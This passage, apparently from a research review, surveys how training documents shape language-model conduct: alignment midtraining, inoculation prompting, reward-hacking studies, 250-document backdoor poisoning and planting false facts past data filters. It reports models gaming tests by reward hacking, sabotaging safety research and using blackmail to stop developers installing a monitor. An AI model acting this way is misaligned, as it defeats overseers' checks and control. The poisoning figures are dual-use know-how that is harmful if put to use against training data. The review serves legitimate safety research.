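Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles and similar sources. For each of these, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. Each model was trained on only one kind, which made up about 1% of its training text. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

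The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. Post-training consisted of finetuning on about two million conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies. The models in the last two rows saw about a tenth as many documents, and only at the end of pretraining.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
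| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Bad conduct added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good conduct added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The good examples didn't need to outnumber the existing text about AI, since the filter that removed such text flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Many of the documents about good conduct describe an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, so a document can mention bad conduct without teaching it, at least when the AI in the story doesn't carry it out.

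Documents about bad conduct had less consistent effects. When the researchers added them throughout training, the model chose the bad action less often after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. When the researchers added the documents at the end instead, the increase in bad choices survived post-training. They didn't train any model on added documents about both good and bad conduct, so the experiment doesn't show how many good examples would offset a given number of bad ones.

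Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of behaviour. Olmo 3 7B, a public model whose post-training data the researchers partly reused, chose the bad action 15% of the time without training on any of these documents. More extensive ordinary training may therefore have much the same effect on these questions as the documents do, although the models differ in other ways.

The results have not carried over well to a stronger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, showing either good or bad conduct, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The model then had reasoning training but no safety training. On the two-option questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still did harm, but the differences were smaller.

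On most of the more realistic chat tests, the two kinds of document produced similar results, and both models did at least as well as one trained on neither. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment more salient to the model. If so, it may matter more that a story is about AI safety than what the AI in it decides to do.

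### Demonstrations labelled as forbidden

Labelling a demonstration of bad conduct as forbidden is the closest parallel to putting a warning on a false document. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues finetuned a model on demonstrations labelled this way, and that it adopted the behaviour at nearly the same rate as a model trained on them without labels. This is a second-hand account, and Penman's own experiments tested only factual claims.

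The likely reason is the same as for warnings on false facts. If a document says that an assistant must never dismiss symptoms of a heart attack, then shows an assistant telling a user with a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen, the model still lowers its loss by predicting the bad advice.

A label that confines bad behaviour to a particular context has worked somewhat better. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents saying that AIs may misbehave in a "quarantine" mode marked by this token, but behave normally elsewhere. Many documents contained a full example of harmful advice, followed by a note explaining that the AI would have answered properly outside the mode.

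The researchers next trained the model on 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the token, to teach it to act as an assistant. Without the token, it then gave no risky advice and misbehaved in only 2% of broader tests. Training on descriptions of bad conduct, even detailed ones, had not made the model copy it in ordinary use.

This seems to conflict with the finding about forbidden demonstrations. One likely reason is that the 200,000 conversations gave the model plenty of practice at answering without the label. The documents also described misbehaviour by AIs in general, while finetuning on demonstrations may train the assistant's own replies directly.

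O'Brien and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the model would behave after later training on examples of bad conduct by the assistant. They finetuned it on about 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gave risky financial, medical or sporting advice, with a system prompt saying it was in quarantine mode. Training on narrow bad behaviour like this often makes a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model finetuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On the broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%.

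The special token did not fully confine the bad behaviour, however. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode", without the token, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. Words such as "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised it. In related experiments, telling the model that it was not in the special mode often still produced the bad behaviour. The models seem to have responded more to the presence of the token than to what the sentence said about it, much as a sentence denying that cakes bake at 450°F still contains that number.

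The model gave risky advice more often when trained on 1.8 billion tokens of these documents than on 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that Negation Neglect may be partly responsible, if the examples of misbehaviour eventually have more effect than the statements confining them to one mode. Documents about a mode in which the AI only talks about baking also reduced misbehaviour, though less, so part of the benefit may come from teaching the model that its behaviour can depend on a mode.

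### Permission in the prompt

A developer can also present bad conduct as acceptable while the model trains on it, a method called inoculation prompting. Researchers introduced it for finetuning on examples of unwanted behaviour, and later tried it against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before the tests run so that no test fails.

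MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reward hack by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely, went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the system prompt said during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but didn't become broadly misaligned. This account comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which also reproduced the effect. It mentions that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

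Permission works better than prohibition. The usual explanation is that cheating without permission is what a badly behaved assistant does, so rewarding it also strengthens that assistant's other traits. If the prompt allows the cheating, the model can learn it as a case of following instructions. The instruction to pretend, which stopped models from learning false claims as true, may have worked in a similar way, by giving them another explanation for the text they were learning to produce.

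The permission has to be relevant. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant prompts were ineffective. Prompts resembling the permission may also bring the behaviour back later. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes to make this harder by teaching the model a new token for the bad trait, using that token as the whole system prompt in training, and removing it from the vocabulary before release.

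### Permission in documents

Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could do the same job in advance, so that a model would be safe even in later training its developers didn't control. They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) from a universe context in which reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary documents, using LoRA and much the same procedure as for false facts.

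The model then had to solve 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, in an environment where it could cheat. The system prompt contained hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, models that learned to hack did so nearly every time. The researchers measured wider misbehaviour by averaging ten scores, most of them from long conversations in which another model tried to provoke misconduct.

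The documents had worked by the usual tests of belief. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view in debate, and judged its own hacked solutions more favourably than the original model did. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to hack without the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. Models whose training prompts gave permission to hack scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

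Some of the gap was there before reinforcement learning. In a test where the model can use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, training on the documents alone raised its rate of misconduct from about zero to about 90%. The researchers aren't sure why, and note that others have criticised this kind of test as unrealistic. With that test excluded, learning to hack still raised the average from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model trained on the documents, but only from 0.265 to 0.298 in the model that wasn't.

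Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an association from pretraining between reward hacking and other bad behaviour. In a second experiment, they tried to create a new association, using 19,000 documents which said that AIs that hack also judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, its moral reasoning appealed to consequences much more often, which did not happen when it learned to hack without the documents. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns later. The researchers suggest that the documents in the first experiment may even have strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment.

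Another possible reason is a mismatch between the documents and the task. The long example the researchers publish praises AIs that find and report loopholes and treats silent exploitation as the danger, but the coding environment rewarded silent exploitation. A model that had learned the documents' message well could still have considered its own hacks bad conduct, although its favourable judgments of those hacks are evidence against this. The researchers accept that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

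Permission in the prompt still reduced misalignment in models already trained on the documents, although one version of the prompt was unreliable. The quarantine documents worked better than these, and their special token was in the prompt throughout the later training on bad conduct. In that work, one set of documents kept misbehaviour low in every run of a reinforcement learning experiment, while prompted permission failed in at least one run. Documents may therefore help most when something in the later training refers back to them.

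### Documents that explain how to behave

Documents can also describe how a model should behave and why. Model Spec midtraining, introduced by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026), trains a model on documents about its specification, the developer's description of the conduct it wants. The model is then finetuned on examples of that conduct. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples and improved its behaviour in situations they didn't cover. Jose and Stastny describe one case in which documents linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, and training a model on one then led it to adopt the other.

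These are second-hand accounts, but Baines and colleagues found a similar effect in their own experiments. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They then finetuned all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both policies gave the same answer, so the examples didn't show which policy was right. When the policies later gave different answers, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

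The documents helped less with rules that the finetuning examples never illustrated. They raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models and from 26% to 37% in the smaller. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these rules with general descriptions of AIs following them. This makes documents less useful for teaching conduct that is hard to demonstrate. The result resembles the one for planted facts, where a model had to be trained on the false temperature in many settings before it would use it in new ones.

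### Endorsing a rule and following it

Training examples that favoured the other policy could undo most of this. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the AI chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter required. The model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, the rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

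The number of tokens can't explain this, but the 164 examples were the only ones in finetuning that distinguished between the two policies. They also had the same form as the test, while the documents only described the task. A few relevant demonstrations can evidently outweigh many descriptions, which suggests that examples of good conduct will have the most effect when they show the assistant itself doing the task.

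In conversation, the model that had stopped following the charter could still recall its rules, and its answers favoured them over profit about as often as before. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, models sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning before choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. Either way, the models could still recall much of what the documents taught but failed to act on it.

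When warnings on false facts fail, the model learns the claim and uses it in practical tasks, and the warning has little effect on either. The forbidden demonstrations seem to fail in the same way, with the model learning the conduct despite the label. The model does learn and repeat the intended message of the charter and the documents about reward hacking, but later training determines how it behaves.

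One reason for the difference may be that training doesn't usually reward a model for acting against a planted fact. A model that has learned to bake cakes at 450°F gains no reward for setting the oven to 350°F, whereas reinforcement learning directly rewards a hack, and the 164 assignments directly train the model to choose the cheap crew. A fairer comparison would plant the cake claim, then reward the model for designing ovens that work at 350°F. The model might still recommend 450°F in conversation but use 350°F in its designs.

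Tests of conduct therefore need to give the model a reason not to behave as desired. Baines and colleagues did this by varying how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Models trained on only neutral assignments kept choosing the charter's crew as the price difference grew. After training on the 164 conflicting examples, models chose it less often as the difference grew, which the researchers couldn't have learned by asking them about the charter.

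## Whether laboratory findings hold for models trained on the open web

Experiments that plant false facts usually start with a finished model and train it on about 20 million tokens of documents that all make one false claim. In a pretraining collection of 10 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up 0.0002% of the text. If the claim were a wrong oven temperature for cakes, the rest would include recipes with the correct temperature, perhaps some pages correcting the wrong one, and a vast amount of text on other subjects. After pretraining, developers train the model further to act as an assistant. They often connect it to a search engine, so it may answer a question about cakes from a page it never trained on.

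Some of these differences should weaken a false claim, because true documents compete with it and models forget. Others may weaken it little, because unrelated text hardly dilutes a claim. Researchers have reproduced several of these conditions, but not all in one experiment.

### Medical misinformation in the training data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a training set so that it made up 0.001% of the tokens. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from this work that a good benchmark score can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

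In a trillion tokens, a share of 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or 20,000 documents of the length used in planting experiments. Slocum and colleagues needed fewer documents than that to plant most of their plausible claims, so even such a small share of a large pretraining run could match the amount used in laboratory experiments.

The effect was much weaker than in the laboratory, where models often adopt a planted claim almost completely. Accurate medical text elsewhere in the training data may have weakened it. But the experiments also measure different things, since Alber and colleagues counted harmful passages, not how firmly a model held a particular claim. Their result shows that a very small amount of false text can do harm, but not how much the true text helped.

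Their defence checks the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases, and doesn't change what the model learns. The review reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (recall) and that 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). This could protect users even if the model has learned the false claim. But it depends on somebody maintaining a reliable database of the subject, which is more realistic for drug interactions than for recent news.

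### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

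Models of every size learned from 250 poisoned documents to write gibberish after the trigger, while still writing normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents also mattered far more than their share when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. In the finetuning tests, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

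The backdoor experiments don't show that 250 web pages could teach a model of any size that cakes bake at 450°F, because almost nothing in the clean data competes with a backdoor. Hardly any other document contains the trigger, so hardly any shows what should follow it. In the repetition formula, t therefore stays close to zero however large the collection is. The finetuning data did include refusals of harmful requests, but only of requests without the trigger, so the model could learn both responses without conflict.

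Recipes that contradict a false oven temperature, on the other hand, increase in number as the collection grows. Suppose that the smallest model's 12 billion tokens include 100 pages giving the correct 350°F. A similar collection of 260 billion tokens, for the largest model, would include about 2,170. According to the formula, an attacker would then need about 2,170 false pages, instead of 100, to raise the probability of the false answer to a half. A constant number of documents might be enough for a claim that nobody contradicts, such as one about an invented dentist, but that number needn't be 250. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief typically emerged only after at least 2,000 documents.

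That figure could be too high for pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned documents when many of them shared a training batch, and they suspect that an attack works only after the model has taken a certain number of training steps on poisoned text. If the same is true of facts, documents scattered through pretraining would each have more effect than documents packed into a short finetuning run. But the model would also have more time to forget each document before it reached the next, so the net effect is hard to predict.

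We also don't know how much of a backdoor would remain in a finished assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. They acknowledge testing only a narrow set of behaviours, and say that more complex ones may need more data.

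### How much planted text survives filtering

False documents can only affect training if they get through the steps that turn web pages into training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often they would. They inserted planted text into copies of real web pages and ran the copies through an openly published pipeline:

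- Text extraction, which discards menus and other clutter, kept the planted text 71.9% of the time.
- Rules about things such as length and repetition then kept 28.8% of the pages.
- Language filters kept 40.4% of those pages, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left.

The last three figures multiply to about 5.5%. After accounting for the many pages where nothing can be planted, Graf and colleagues estimate the overall chance of inclusion at about 0.13% per page.

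The filters remove most planted text, but they remove most ordinary text too. Filtering kept 5.5% of pages with planted text and not much more, 7.2%, of pages with genuine text in the same places. The filters select for well-formed, readable English, and false statements can meet that standard. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from cruder kinds of poison, including gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of planted claims survived. False facts may therefore pass through data preparation more easily than the kind of poison that has the clearest evidence of working in small numbers.

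The estimates come from one pipeline and one public crawl of the web. Commercial developers collect and filter their data differently, so their figures could be much higher or lower.

### Whether false answers lead to false decisions

Most chatbot users want help with something, such as a briefing or a plan, and a false fact matters to them if it changes the result. Tian and Rizoiu used the capitals game, in which a fixed rule picks a city from a model's answers, as a controlled test of whether a false fact does so.

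False training made the rule pick the planted capital only somewhat more often, but it also made the rule pick wrong cities that nobody had planted. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may pick a third city. Overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. The largest drop was in Gemma 2 9B, from 88.1% to 61.7%, although the rule picked the planted capital only 10.3 points more often. A developer who checked only for the planted answer would miss most of these errors.

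A model could answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the planted one in 63 games. In 26 of those games, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

The bushfire experiment is closer to real use because its false text came from actual Facebook posts and its prompts asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings. Training on the false posts affected briefings most. The model trained on them claimed arson arrests in seven of nine briefings, while models trained on corrected posts or neutral text never did. Across all prompt types, 15 answers made this claim, but only seven gave the posts' figure of 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13.

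This finetuning run shows that a false claim can appear in a model's practical writing without a trigger. But the run was short, with only 256,000 tokens of training text, and it covered one family of claims. In pretraining, far more text would follow the posts, and some of it would probably contradict them.

### Corrections that chatbots find online

Fact-checkers publish their corrections on the web, but it is hard to test whether these work on commercial chatbots. A chatbot with live search can get its answer from its weights or from a page it has just found.

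The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing fact checks on them. Multiple models gave misinformation in both rounds. Any effect of a fact check in a test like this probably has little to do with training, since a new article can't affect a model's weights until developers train on it. Models may have made errors in the second round because their search missed the fact check, because pages repeating the claim outweighed it, or because they answered without searching. Some of the misinformation was about AI-generated images, which a model may not have recognised as fake.

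Chatbots did better in an experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise of a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

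Since the stories were so recent, the right answers more likely came from search than from training. Training could still have helped in a general way, because a model trained on a lot of text about wartime propaganda may answer such a question more cautiously.

Search can also introduce errors. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%, so on these figures much of the apparent doubling came from answering questions they would once have declined. If all the other responses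 debunked the claim, debunking also rose, from 51% to 65%.

The timing of corrections may also matter. Chatbots gave a false answer or no answer 40% of the time in June 2025 and 25% of the time in July. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July had fewer fast-moving stories, while in June events outpaced the fact checks that chatbots could find. This fits a model that relies on whatever its search returns, although the questions also changed with the news.

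A later Full Fact test included facts that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation. But on 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A good search would have corrected that answer, but training alone could produce it, because almost everything written before a model's knowledge cutoff would name Starmer.

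When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Developers don't normally change a model's weights from one day to the next and back, so the more likely causes are different search results or randomness in text generation.

Turning search off is the best way to test what a model has learned from published corrections. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a study that tested models on claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Models that relied only on built-in knowledge checked the claims poorly, and giving them curated evidence helped most. Most of the claims were older than the test, so some of PolitiFact's verdicts may well have been in the models' training data. If so, including those corrections in the training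 data wasn't enough to make the models reliable.

Retracted scientific papers raise a similar problem, because a retraction is a warning published after the false document. A journal may mark a paper as retracted on its own site while older copies and articles that cite it remain unmarked. A model could then train on the finding many times and on the notice only a few. If the model presents the finding as sound with search turned off, and the retraction came well before its knowledge cutoff, training is the likely cause. If it does so only with search turned on, it has probably found an unmarked copy. Experiments with warnings on false documents suggest that even a notice on every copy might do little to stop a model from learning the finding as true during training, but it should help a model that reads it while answering.

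### Removing false documents or keeping them with corrections

Developers who find false documents in their training data can delete them, or keep them and add corrections. Deletion is clearly better than adding a plain warning, because models mostly learn the claim despite the warning. It is less clear whether deletion is better than adding true documents. The table uses results from the bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, in which the neutral text represents training data after a perfect filter has removed the false documents. The last column counts how often checking a model's figure for the number of people charged against thresholds of 50 and 100 gave the wrong result.

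| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Wrong results in the threshold test |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

Removing the false posts prevented the arson story about as well as correcting them did, since the difference between one answer and three is too small to be meaningful. Corrected posts did better in the threshold test, presumably because neutral text gave the model no information about the number, but no model gave the exact figure of 24 at the end of training. Because the corrected posts replaced the false ones, this result supports adding true documents but not leaving false ones in.

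*Layer of Truth* provides the closest evidence on leaving false documents in the training data. True texts protected models well when they outnumbered false ones nine to one, but much less when the numbers were equal. Under the repetition formula, deleting false documents also takes far fewer changes than adding enough true ones to outnumber them.

Deletion, however, requires finding the false documents. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening as impractical and too expensive at the scale of modern training sets. Automatic quality filters aren't designed to detect falsehood, and a filter that searches for one false detail can miss the misleading part of a document. For example, a filter that removed documents containing "183" would have kept the bushfire passages that combined the correct figure with the arrest wording, and those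 passages led to claims of arson arrests in 58.3% of responses.

A broader filter that deletes every page mentioning baking a cake at 450°F will also delete the pages explaining why that is a mistake. A developer would do better to delete the documents that assert the claim and keep the ones that discuss it as false, but this takes a filter that can tell them apart. Language models can often recognise a false document in context, so they could do some of this sorting, at least for claims that conflict with what they have already learned.

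Filtering every false page out of the training data would still leave those pages on the web, where a chatbot's search can find them. False search results can sway a model even if it never trained on the claim. Deletion alone gives the model no information that contradicts such a page, but training it on true documents about the subject might make it less likely to accept the page's claim.
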